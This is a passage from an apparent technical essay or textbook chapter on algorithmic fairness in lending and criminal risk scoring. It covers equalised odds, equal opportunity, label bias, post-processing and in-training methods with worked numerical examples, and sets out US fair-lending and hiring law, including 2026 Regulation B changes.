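They made the same point with the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, courts should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise detention rates among people who would not reoffend would need thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The paper prints these the other way round, but this must be a slip, because it then describes white defendants as facing the overly strict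 standard. With these thresholds, courts would detain some fairly low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often come from their own communities.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenged the argument that equal error rates encourage better data. In the Broward data, predictions of violent crime were slightly more accurate for Black defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, although a far larger share of the Black defendants who would not reoffend were above the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 25%, this gap in error rates would close if the predictions for Black defendants worsened until their AUC fell to 0.57. A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence that a lender has worse information about one group. Blattner and Nelson did find worse information about minority mortgage applicants, but they did so by measuring the accuracy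 of the scores.

### The case for comparing error rates anyway

Defenders of error rates can answer that a risk estimate describes a person's record rather than the person. In the example, 320 of the 800 people in group b with weak records would repay, but the lender refuses all of them because it can't tell them apart from the rest using the features it has. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the choice of features shapes the spread of risk. They describe a bank that discriminates by scoring people on postal code alone, even though its score is calibrated and it applies a single threshold. Their remedy is to use all the available information, but a lender that does so will still misjudge some people, and more of them may belong to one group.

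Kleinberg and colleagues stressed that people who would not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than their counterparts in another group. Chouldechova showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else, the average sentences of two groups' non-reoffenders differ by the difference in the groups' false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. In the COMPAS data, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not. They were still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

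McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, made the disagreement more precise. Under equalised odds,

difference in acceptance rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

If a lender accepts 90% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default in both groups, a 30-point difference in repayment rates becomes an 18-point difference in acceptance rates. A lender whose predictions are informative but imperfect must therefore accept the two groups at more similar rates than they repay. Critics can call this a distortion, but McNamara concluded instead that using trends across groups to predict what individuals will do is risky.

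The objection from risk distributions gives good reason not to treat every gap as proof of discrimination, and not to close a gap without counting the resulting defaults. But a single threshold shows only that the lender applied one standard to everyone, and the 320 applicants who were refused but would have repaid are still harmed.

The case for a single threshold also depends on the assumption, which Corbett-Davies and Goel state openly, that a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it. If refusing a creditworthy person does more harm in a group with little wealth, a lower threshold for that group may be justified. They prefer to debate those harms directly rather than require equal error rates. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) strengthened this position in a revised paper with the same title. They proved that, for a broad class of goals, common fairness criteria almost always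 lead to policies that some feasible alternative beats on every goal. In their example, a college that adopted such criteria would admit a class both less diverse and less academically prepared than it could have had. They also cite a 2019 Idaho bill, never passed, that would have required equal error rates from the tools courts use before trial.

People's views of fairness may depend on why performance differs between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-prediction systems. Participants favoured equal accuracy when they were told nothing about how well models did on each racial group separately, or were told that the models did equally well. When told that the models did better on one group, participants tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. The study is weak evidence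 about equal opportunity, because it measured views on overall accuracy and recruited many participants through engineering and data science networks.

### When the label is wrong

Calibration, risk thresholds and equal error rates all rely on the label Y, so they can all mislead if it is wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel called this label bias and thought it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. COMPAS researchers want to know who reoffends, but they can observe only arrests or convictions. Police may patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so catch a larger share of the offenders there. Many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

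Such errors can make a fair tool look unfair. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 defendants, of whom 600 will not reoffend and 400 will. In both groups, a tool labels 90% of those who will not reoffend and 30% of those who will as low-risk, so it satisfies equalised odds. Police catch 200 of the 400 reoffenders in the lightly policed group and 360 in the heavily policed one, regardless of the tool's labels.

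| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 800 | 640 |
| Of these, labelled low risk | 600 | 552 |
| Measured true positive rate | 75% | 86% |

An auditor who uses arrests as the label finds an 11-point gap that appears to disadvantage the lightly policed group. The gap arises because more of that group's reoffenders go undetected and are counted as people who did not reoffend. Closing the gap would mean treating the lightly policed group more leniently or the heavily policed group more harshly.

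No formula can correct a biased label without information about how the errors arose, but a better label is sometimes available. Corbett-Davies and Goel reported evidence that arrests for violent crime match victims' descriptions of offenders fairly well, while drug arrests are biased against minorities. Errors in the features are easier to handle. If the labels are accurate, a model that includes group membership can learn that a past drug arrest is less predictive for Black defendants than for white ones.

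Corbett-Davies and Goel considered loans a simpler case because failure to pay is the event the lender wants to predict. That is true once someone has a loan, but the lender must still define default, and the Federal Reserve's broad and narrow measures gave very different rates. Lenders also have no repayment records for the people they refused, so they must estimate how many would have repaid before they can calculate a true positive rate.

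### When people respond to the stakes

The impossibility theorems take each group's base rate as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, asked what happens if people choose their own label in anticipation of the decision. In their model, complying with a requirement (Y = 1) costs each person some amount c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which the authors call the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if

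c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are low enough, and an institution can change that share by changing the stakes. Penn and Patty proved that, in this model, the institution can always achieve equalised odds and equal PPV together. It first equalises the error rates, adding random noise to decisions where necessary, and then adjusts the stakes for each group until the base rates match. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the theorems, so this result does not contradict them.

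The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Suppose the true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% in both groups. If a favourable decision is worth 1 to everybody, 73% of the low-cost group and 34% of the high-cost group comply. To raise the high-cost group's compliance to 73%, the institution has to make a favourable decision worth about 2.67 to that group. A lender might do this by charging them less interest. Penn and Patty showed that unequal stakes are unavoidable if compliance costs are systematically higher in one group, as they are here. If the two groups' cost distributions cross at a suitable point, equal stakes can be enough.

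As in the earlier model of people deciding whether to become qualified, equal error rates give both groups the same incentive if the stakes are equal. Penn and Patty cite Jung and colleagues, who went further in 2020 and showed that the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates if the available evidence is equally informative about both groups. That rule is not a single risk threshold, because it takes account of how people will respond to it.

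These results assume that people know how the classifier works, can choose their label, and all want the favourable decision. Penn and Patty suggest tax compliance as a suitable case and exclude outcomes that are fixed or already in the past, such as a medical diagnosis. The institution must also be free to set different stakes for different groups, and it needs to know how compliance costs are distributed within each group to set them correctly. Loan repayment fits only partly, because borrowers can choose to budget carefully but can't fully control whether they lose their jobs.

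## Enforcing the criterion after training

A lender can equalize error rates without building a new model by changing only how it turns the existing model's output into decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed this approach, which researchers call post-processing. The adjusted decision, written Ỹ, may depend only on the model's output, the applicant's group and a random draw. To choose the adjustment, the lender needs to know how often each combination of output, group and outcome occurs in past data. For a yes/no prediction and two groups, the eight counts in a table like the invented lender's are enough. Because the lender needs only these totals, it can adjust a score that it buys from another company without seeing how the score works, and it could add random noise to the totals to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

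### Adjusting a yes/no prediction

Suppose a lender buys yes/no recommendations from a vendor. In each group, it can choose two probabilities: p, the chance that it accepts an applicant whom the vendor recommends, and q, the chance that it accepts one whom the vendor advises against. If the vendor's recommendations have a false positive rate f and a true positive rate t in that group, the lender's own rates are

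false positive rate = pf + q(1 − f)

true positive rate = pt + q(1 − t).

With p = 1 and q = 0, the lender follows the vendor and gets the rates (f, t). With both probabilities at 0 it refuses everyone, which gives (0, 0), and with both at 1 it accepts everyone, which gives (1, 1). With p = 0 and q = 1 it does the opposite of what the vendor recommends and gets (1 − f, 1 − t). On a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, these four points are the corners of a polygon. By varying p and q, the lender can reach exactly the points in this polygon.

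Each group has its own polygon. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the polygons overlap. Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups' points be at the same height. The lender's expected loss and the conditions for either criterion are linear in the four acceptance probabilities, two for each group. Finding the best adjustment is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

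For example, let groups 0 and 1 each have 3,200 applicants, half of whom would repay, and let a wrongly refused repayer cost as much as a wrongly accepted defaulter. The vendor's false and true positive rates are (0.2, 0.8) in group 0 and (0.1, 0.6) in group 1. With subscripts for the groups, equalised odds requires

0.2p₀ + 0.8q₀ = 0.1p₁ + 0.9q₁

0.8p₀ + 0.2q₀ = 0.6p₁ + 0.4q₁.

Because half of each group repays and both mistakes cost the same, the best common point is the one where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. The upper edge of group 0's polygon climbs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), with a slope of 4. The upper edge of group 1's polygon climbs to (0.1, 0.6) and then flattens, running to (1, 1) with a slope of 4/9. The two edges cross where

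4f = 0.6 + (4/9)(f − 0.1),

which gives a false positive rate of 0.15625 and a true positive rate of 0.625. To the left of this point, the lender would lose true positives faster than it shed false ones, and to the right it would gain false positives faster than true ones.

The lender can put both groups there by keeping a random 25/32 of group 0's acceptances, keeping all of group 1's, and accepting a random 1/16 of group 1's rejections. For equal opportunity, the solution with the lowest loss is to keep a random three quarters of group 0's acceptances and leave group 1's decisions unchanged, which makes both true positive rates 0.6.

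| | Group 0: repayers, defaulters accepted | Group 1: repayers, defaulters accepted | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's recommendations | 1,280 and 320 | 960 and 160 | 22.5% |
| Equalised odds | 1,000 and 250 | 1,000 and 250 | 26.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 960 and 240 | 960 and 160 | 26.25% |

The lender could also satisfy equal opportunity by raising group 1's true positive rate to 0.8. It would have to accept half of the group 1 applicants it now rejects, including 720 who would default, and the overall error rate would be 28.75%. The linear program minimises loss, so this is not its solution.

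### When both groups get worse

In this example, equalised odds makes predictions worse for both groups, even though its purpose is to protect the group with the poorer predictions. The error rate rises from 20% to 26.6% in group 0 and from 25% to 26.6% in group 1.

The common predictions are worse than either group's own predictions, because neither group is harder to predict at every false positive rate. The upper edge of group 0's polygon is lower than group 1's at false positive rates below about 16%, and higher above that. The common point must lie on or below both edges, so neither group can stay at its own best corner. If one polygon had contained the other, the group with the smaller polygon could have kept its original rates.

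How much this matters depends on whom the errors harm. In group 1, equalised odds costs the lender money but gives loans to 40 more people who would repay and 90 more who would default, although those who default may regret borrowing. In group 0, 280 people who would repay and 70 who would default lose their loans. The objection is stronger in cancer screening, where a missed tumour and a false alarm both harm the patient, so a higher error rate in both groups could leave both worse off.

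Equal opportunity does not avoid the problem. The definition permits levelling down, and here group 0's error rate rises to 27.5%, higher than under equalised odds, while group 1's decisions do not change.

Hardt and colleagues replied to such objections with their argument about incentives. They also advised lenders to invest in better features and more data first, and to use post-processing only when that is no longer possible. In the example, the lender meets equalised odds by turning away 350 of the 1,600 people in group 0 whom the vendor recommended. It chooses them by lot because it can't tell the strong applicants from the marginal ones. The lender could improve on this by asking the vendor for the score behind each recommendation, which would let it give strong applicants a better chance.

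### Adjusting a score

With a score, the lender can satisfy equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group. It draws a horizontal line across the ROC plot at the true positive rate it wants, finds where the line meets each group's curve, and uses the thresholds at those points. If the curves have no jumps, the lender doesn't need random draws.

The lender still has to choose the height of the line. Hardt and colleagues showed that the loss is a convex function of the true positive rate, so it can't have several separate low points. The lender can use ternary search to find the lowest loss, comparing the loss at two heights that divide the range into thirds, discarding the outer third next to the worse one, and repeating. Twenty rounds narrow the range from 0–100% to about 0.03 percentage points.

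Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point on the plot, and their curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts everyone or nobody. At a true positive rate of 60%, the hypothetical lender's false positive rate is 5% in group a and 20% in group b. No single threshold for group a gives both a 60% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate.

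The lender can solve this by randomising between two thresholds. It accepts everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability. This lets it reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal, and where the curve has a dent, any point up to the straight line that bridges it. Equalised odds is possible wherever the groups' regions overlap. If none of the curves has a dent, the upper edge of the overlap at each false positive rate is the lowest of the groups' curves, so the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is that of the group with the worst predictions at that rate.

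The hypothetical lender could leave group b at its original cutoff and refuse a random third of the people in group a whom it used to accept. This is the same as applying group a's old cutoff with probability 2/3 and a cutoff too high for anyone to meet with probability 1/3. The lender then accepts 480 of 800 repayers (60%) and 40 of 200 defaulters (20%) in group a, the same rates as in group b. It makes a profit of 400 from group a and 100 from group b, for a total of 500, compared with 560 when it met equal opportunity by raising group a's cutoff. Both policies refuse 240 more repayers in group a than the original cutoff did, but the higher cutoff also excludes 50 of the 60 defaulters previously accepted, while the lottery excludes only 20.

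The lottery is also hard to justify to the people it turns away. Two applicants from the same group with identical records can get different decisions, and the lender can give no reason except chance. Lenders can avoid the lottery only where the groups' curves meet at a useful point, or match along their whole length, as they did for the profiling and wealth scores.

### How close post-processing comes to the best classifier

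Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a perfect score after training, using only the score and the group A, can achieve as low an expected loss as building the criterion into the model from the start. Let R* be the true probability of repayment given everything the lender records, including the group. For any loss function and any oblivious criterion, some classifier that uses only R* and A satisfies the criterion with an expected loss as low as that of any classifier that satisfies it using the full records.

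To see why, suppose a lender has the best such classifier built on full records. For each applicant, the lender picks a random record from people with the same R* and group, and gives the applicant the decision the classifier would make on that record. Everyone with the same R* and group has the same chance of repaying, whatever else is in their record. Swapping the records therefore leaves the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and decisions unchanged, so the error rates and the loss stay the same.

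Real lenders have only an estimate, R̂. For this case Hardt and colleagues proved a bound:

expected loss from R̂ ≤ lowest possible loss + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*).

Both losses are for classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, and the same bound holds for equal opportunity. Among people with a given group and outcome, such as repayers in group b, the share who score above a threshold may differ between R̂ and R*. The distance d, called the conditional Kolmogorov distance, is the largest such difference over all thresholds and all four combinations of group and outcome.

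The proof assumes that each mistake adds a loss of at most 1, so we can read the loss as an error rate. If d is 0.01, post-processing adds at most 2.8 percentage points to the lowest possible error rate. If d is 0.1, the bound is 28 points, which is a very weak guarantee. The bound can also be much too pessimistic. A score equal to half of R* ranks everyone in the same order as R*, so post-processing it adds no error, but its distance from R* can be large because the two scores put different shares of people above the same threshold.

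The theorem therefore supports post-processing mainly for models that already estimate repayment well in every group. When the model is too simple for the data, the post-processed classifier can be far from optimal. Hardt and colleagues also warned that even a nearly optimal classifier may perform poorly if the features are weak.

### The credit score study

To measure what the criteria cost, Hardt and colleagues used the 2003 TransRisk data, which contained 301,536 scores from the credit bureau TransUnion. The scores ranged from 300 to 850 and covered four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

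American lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best interest rates. At that score, 82% of people did not default on any account. The study modelled a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so accepting a defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would not default. To maximise profit, this lender sets a separate cutoff for each group, at the score where 82% of the group's members with that score do not default. The table gives the share of that profit the lender would keep under four other policies.

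| Policy | What is equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The score cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Acceptance rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Acceptance rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate among everyone | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. The equal opportunity cutoff for each group lies between the profit-maximising cutoff and the demographic parity cutoff. Demographic parity turns the disadvantage of Black people who would not default into an advantage.

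Equalised odds costs the lender 19.8%, more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The scores are most accurate for white people, so under equal opportunity the lender can screen out white defaulters more effectively than defaulters in other groups. Equalised odds prevents this by requiring defaulters to qualify equally often in every group. The lender then lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in all four groups. The objection that everyone can lose from equalised odds therefore applies to real credit scores as well as to the worked example.

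These percentages don't forecast what a bank would lose, because the imagined lender treats a default on any account as its own loss, while only about 2% of new loans went bad at the 620 cutoff. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. They also calculated profits for the same population they used to set the cutoffs, so the results don't show whether cutoffs from 2003 would have kept the rates equal among later borrowers.

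### Whether American lenders and employers may use group thresholds

All of these policies except the race-blind one require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and to treat groups differently. In the United States, that is generally illegal for race and sex in lending and hiring.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status, and Congress extended it in 1976 to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the act through Regulation B. In that regulation, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering a prohibited ground in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, unless the law provides an exception. A lender that set a cutoff of 600 for one race and 650 for another would break this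 rule, even if its only aim was to equalise true positive rates.

Most lenders also lack data on A. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids them to ask an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for data that the government requires, for instance on mortgages, and for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance and must tell applicants that they need not answer. A lender can therefore sometimes learn A to look for discrimination, but may not use it to set cutoffs.

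Age is a partial exception. The regulation lets a statistically sound scoring system use it as a predictor, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders may also favour these applicants. A lender may lower their cutoff if the score rejects too many who are creditworthy, but if younger applicants have the lower true positive rate, it may not equalise the rates by raising the cutoff for older applicants.

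Federal pressure on lenders to reduce unintended gaps weakened in 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it fell disproportionately on a protected group without sufficient justification. In April, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test on the grounds that the act does not authorise this kind of liability, known as disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, according to the same document. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Lenders can still be liable for a neutral criterion that works as a proxy if it is designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. A lender that replaced race with surnames or postal codes in its group thresholds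 would therefore still be at risk.

The new rule also narrowed special purpose credit programmes, the main lawful way for a lender to consider race or sex. These programmes let lenders offer loans to a class of people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, describes new prohibitions and restrictions on programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

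Civil rights groups are challenging the changes in court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, announced a suit in the federal court for Massachusetts on 29 October. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. A victory for the plaintiffs could restore the effects test, but it would not legalise racial cutoffs in ordinary lending.

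The law on hiring is even more explicit. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2*, has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same section makes employers liable for practices with a disparate impact unless they can show the practice is job-related and a business necessity. An employer whose test produces unequal results may therefore have to change or justify the test, but can't correct the results with group-specific thresholds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, is preparing to withdraw its guidelines on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but this would not change the statute.

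### Post-processing methods from 2025 and 2026

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) extends the ROC construction to several criteria at once. The method chooses target rates for each group within the region that group's ROC curve allows, then mixes group thresholds to reach those targets while changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

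Positive predictive value is a ratio that depends on the true and false positive rates, so a condition on it does not fit into a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban solved this by fixing a common value that each group's predictive value must come close to, which makes the condition linear in those rates. Their method tries many such values, solves a linear program for each and keeps the best solution. On COMPAS and a set of American census incomes, it achieved approximate demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive values together, with a loss of accuracy close to the smallest possible.

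This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the criteria hold only within a tolerance. In the COMPAS data, about 49% of the Black defendants and 61% of the white defendants did not reoffend. A tool that accepted 70% of the non-reoffenders and 35% of the reoffenders in both groups would satisfy equalised odds exactly. Its acceptance rates would be 52% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, and its predictive values 66% and 76%, so a tolerance of about ten points would cover all three criteria. The invented lender's base rates are 30 points apart. If its true and false positive rates were 90% and 30% in both groups, it would need a tolerance of 18 points, which is so wide that a claim to satisfy all three criteria would mean little.

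Users of any post-processor also need to know how much accuracy it loses unnecessarily. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimated the lowest possible error rate for each permitted equal opportunity gap. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of having Y = 1. It can ignore other features for the same reason Hardt and colleagues' optimal classifier can.

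The thresholds behind the estimate have a simple form. Suppose that both kinds of mistake cost the same and that group a has the higher true positive rate. If someone in group a has probability η of repaying, accepting them instead of refusing them improves expected accuracy by 2η − 1. It also widens the gap in proportion to η/πₐ, where πₐ is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay. If we charge a price λ for widening the gap and pay the same price for narrowing it, the lender should accept applicants with

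η ≥ 1/(2 − λ/πₐ) in group a

η ≥ 1/(2 + λ/π_b) in group b.

With λ = 0, both thresholds are 50%. For the invented lender, πₐ is 0.4 and π_b is 0.25, so setting λ to 0.1 raises the threshold for group a to 57% and lowers it for group b to 42%. To find the λ that reduces the gap to the permitted size, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly halve the range of possible values.

In the experiments, the estimated minimum was almost always below the error rates of competing methods, as a true minimum should be. On census data, it stayed below them even when the probabilities came from an ordinary logistic regression. But the estimate depends on those probabilities, so if they are systematically wrong for one group, a lender could misjudge both the gap between groups and how much closing it would raise the error rate.

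Because of legal limits, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, use one threshold for everybody instead of group thresholds. They choose it by minimising a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the largest gap in true positive rates between groups. They use group membership to set the threshold but not to apply it to individuals. They also assume that an institution can help only a limited share of people, as when a hospital has a fixed number of beds. If the preferred threshold would select too many people, they raise it until the number fits.

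In tests on three data sets, this capacity limit determined the threshold in more than 80% of configurations. In those cases, putting more weight on equal true positive rates changed no decisions. When the institution could help at most 25% of people, the method still found between 41% and 70% of the high-risk cases. That is useful for allocating scarce help, but it doesn't produce equal opportunity. With a single threshold, each group's true positive rate depends on its own ROC curve, and the gap between groups is certain to close only when the institution selects everyone or nobody. An institution that must use one threshold at a fixed capacity can narrow the gap only by changing the score.

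## Enforcing the criterion during training

Post-processing needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and it can use only the information that survives in the model's output. A lender can instead build the criterion into the fitting of the model. Among all classifiers h of some type, it looks for the one with the lowest error on past applicants whose equal opportunity gap stays within a cap ε:

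minimise error(h) subject to |TPRₐ(h) − TPR_b(h)| ≤ ε.

The lender computes the error and both true positive rates from labelled training data. It has to know each person's group in those data, but if h uses only the features X, the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

### Why the problem is hard

Most software fits a model by repeatedly adjusting its coefficients slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This fails for a true positive rate because the rate is a ratio of counts. In the invented lender's group b, it is the number of accepted repayers divided by 500, so it jumps by 0.2 percentage points when one repayer crosses the threshold. A tiny change in the coefficients usually moves no one across the threshold and leaves the rate unchanged. The rate's slope with respect to the coefficients is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to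 adjust them.

The error rate has the same defect, but statisticians routinely address it by replacing the count of errors with a smooth convex loss, a bowl-shaped function on which every downhill path leads to the lowest level. This remedy doesn't carry over to the gap, which is a difference between two rates. Subtracting one convex function from another can produce a surface with many separate valleys, and the software may stop in a poor one.

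Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proved that no reformulation can remove the difficulty in general. They studied linear classifiers, which accept an applicant when a weighted sum of the features is high enough, and measured errors with a convex loss. Coming close to the best such classifier with equalised odds takes exponential time in the worst case, if a conjecture about the hardness of certain logic problems is true. To prove this, they started from a prediction problem already believed to be hard, added a second group containing only two kinds of people, and chose the numbers so that any classifier with nearly equal error rates in both groups must also make progress on the original problem. Real lending data may be much easier than this construction, but practical methods still have to either replace the gap with a more convenient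 quantity or rely on a step that works well in practice without a guarantee.

### A covariance in place of the gap

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, worked on equal error rates at the same time as Hardt and colleagues. Their method looks at how far refused repayers fall short instead of counting them. Let d be an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the classifier accepts. For equal opportunity, each person in the training data gets a value g:

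g = min(0, d) for a repayer, and g = 0 for a defaulter.

An accepted repayer has g = 0, and a refused one has a negative g that moves further below zero as the shortfall grows. The lender then fits the model as usual while keeping the covariance between g and group membership between −c and c, for some small c. Zafar and colleagues adapted this method from their earlier paper, *Fairness Constraints* (2015), which constrained the covariance between group membership and d across all applicants and aimed at equal acceptance rates.

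With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average values of g. These averages change gradually with the coefficients, so the software can use their slope to adjust the coefficients. The constraint still isn't convex, but convex-concave programming often handles constraints of this kind well, though it can miss the best solution. It replaces the part that makes the constraint nonconvex with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution.

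The covariance can also be zero when the gap in true positive rates is wide. The invented lender refuses 80 repayers in group a and 200 in group b. If their average shortfall is 0.5 in group a and 0.2 in group b, the total is 40 in each group of 1,000, so the covariance is zero even though the gap is 30 points. Equal rates can also produce a nonzero covariance. With true positive rates of 90% in both groups, the lender would refuse 80 repayers in group a and 50 in group b, and the covariance would not be zero if their shortfalls were alike. The distortion arises because the formula averages over everyone in a group, including defaulters, and the groups have different base rates. A lender that uses this method should therefore check the actual rates after training.

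Zafar and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with equal base rates, where this distortion does not arise. In one data set, an ordinary model made more errors of both kinds in the same group, with false positive rates of 33% and 8% and false negative rates of 26% and 12%. Constraining one rate could widen the gap in the other, and constraining both reduced accuracy well below the original 80%. In another data set, one group had more false positives and the other had more false negatives. Constraining either rate closed both gaps, because the same shift of the boundary corrected both. Equal opportunity may therefore bring a lender closer to equalised odds or further from them, depending on which of these patterns its data follow.

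In the same tests, the model was about as accurate as Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds when it could use the group attribute A at decision time. Without A, it lost roughly another 5% of accuracy.

### Turning the constraint into weights

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) constrained the true positive rates directly. Their method needs only software that can fit a classifier to weighted examples, which many packages can do. It also works for equalised odds and demographic parity, but not for calibration.

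It begins by putting a price on violations. For two groups and equal opportunity, we can write the Lagrangian, which combines the error and the priced violations, as

L = error(h) + λ₁(TPRₐ − TPR_b − ε) + λ₂(TPR_b − TPRₐ − ε).

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are nonnegative weights that penalize a gap beyond the cap, one for each direction. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses classifiers to minimize L, and the other chooses the multipliers, whose sum is at most B, to maximize it. When neither player can gain much by changing strategy, the first player's choice has close to the lowest error that the constraint allows.

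Only the difference λ = λ₁ − λ₂ affects which classifier is best at given prices. Suppose the invented lender's 2,000 applicants are the training data. Refusing a repayer adds 1/2,000 to the error. Accepting a repayer from group a raises that group's true positive rate by 1/800, which adds λ/800 to L, and accepting one from group b subtracts λ/500. If we multiply everything by 2,000, minimising L becomes the same as minimising the number of errors with these weights:

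- repayers in group a: 1 − 2.5λ
- repayers in group b: 1 + 4λ
- defaulters: 1.

The algorithm keeps a running total for each direction, θ₁ and θ₂, both zero at the start, and computes the prices from them:

λ₁ = B exp(θ₁) / (1 + exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)),

with θ₂ in the numerator for λ₂. Let B = 1, ε = 0.02 and the step size be 1. In round one both prices are 1/3, so λ = 0 and the software fits an ordinary unweighted model. Suppose it produces the lender's original true positive rates of 90% and 60%. The gap of 0.30 is 0.28 above the cap in one direction, and the opposite gap of −0.30 is 0.32 below it. The totals become θ₁ = 0.28 and θ₂ = −0.32, which gives prices of 0.434 and 0.238, and λ = 0.196.

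Round two therefore halves the weight of group a's repayers and nearly doubles the weight of group b's. If the new model overshoots, accepting 80% of repayers in group a and 85% in group b, the update lowers λ to 0.163 and moves the weights part of the way back.

| Round | λ | Weight of repayers in a | Weight of repayers in b | Resulting true positive rates (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 90%, 60% |
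| 2 | 0.196 | 0.51 | 1.78 | 80%, 85% |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.59 | 1.65 | – |

If λ rises above 0.4, the weight of group a's repayers turns negative. The method then gives them a positive weight and the opposite label, so it levels down by training the software to refuse people who repaid.

The method outputs a mixture of the models from every round. For each applicant, the lender picks a round at random and applies that round's model. After the two rounds above, the mixture would accept 85% of repayers in group a and 72.5% in group b, and further rounds would narrow the gap. As with post-processing, chance can decide an application. But if X leaves out the group, two applicants with the same record have the same probability of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. A lender that wants a fixed rule can train one model for each of a range of λ values and keep the one that best balances error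 and gap. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this model may be somewhat less accurate or slightly exceed the cap.

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee lets the gap exceed the cap by about 1/B. With a B of 1, as in my example, the gap could therefore be any size, and a lender that wants to keep it within two percentage points of the cap needs a B of about 50. The guarantee also assumes that the software finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round, and the hardness result applies to this step. In their experiments, they used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth substitute for the error.

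With this substitute, the method generally matched or beat the alternatives on the census income, COMPAS, law school and Dutch census data sets. Post-processing reduced the gap until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error rate was sometimes higher than the new method's at an equally small gap.

### A second model that guesses the group

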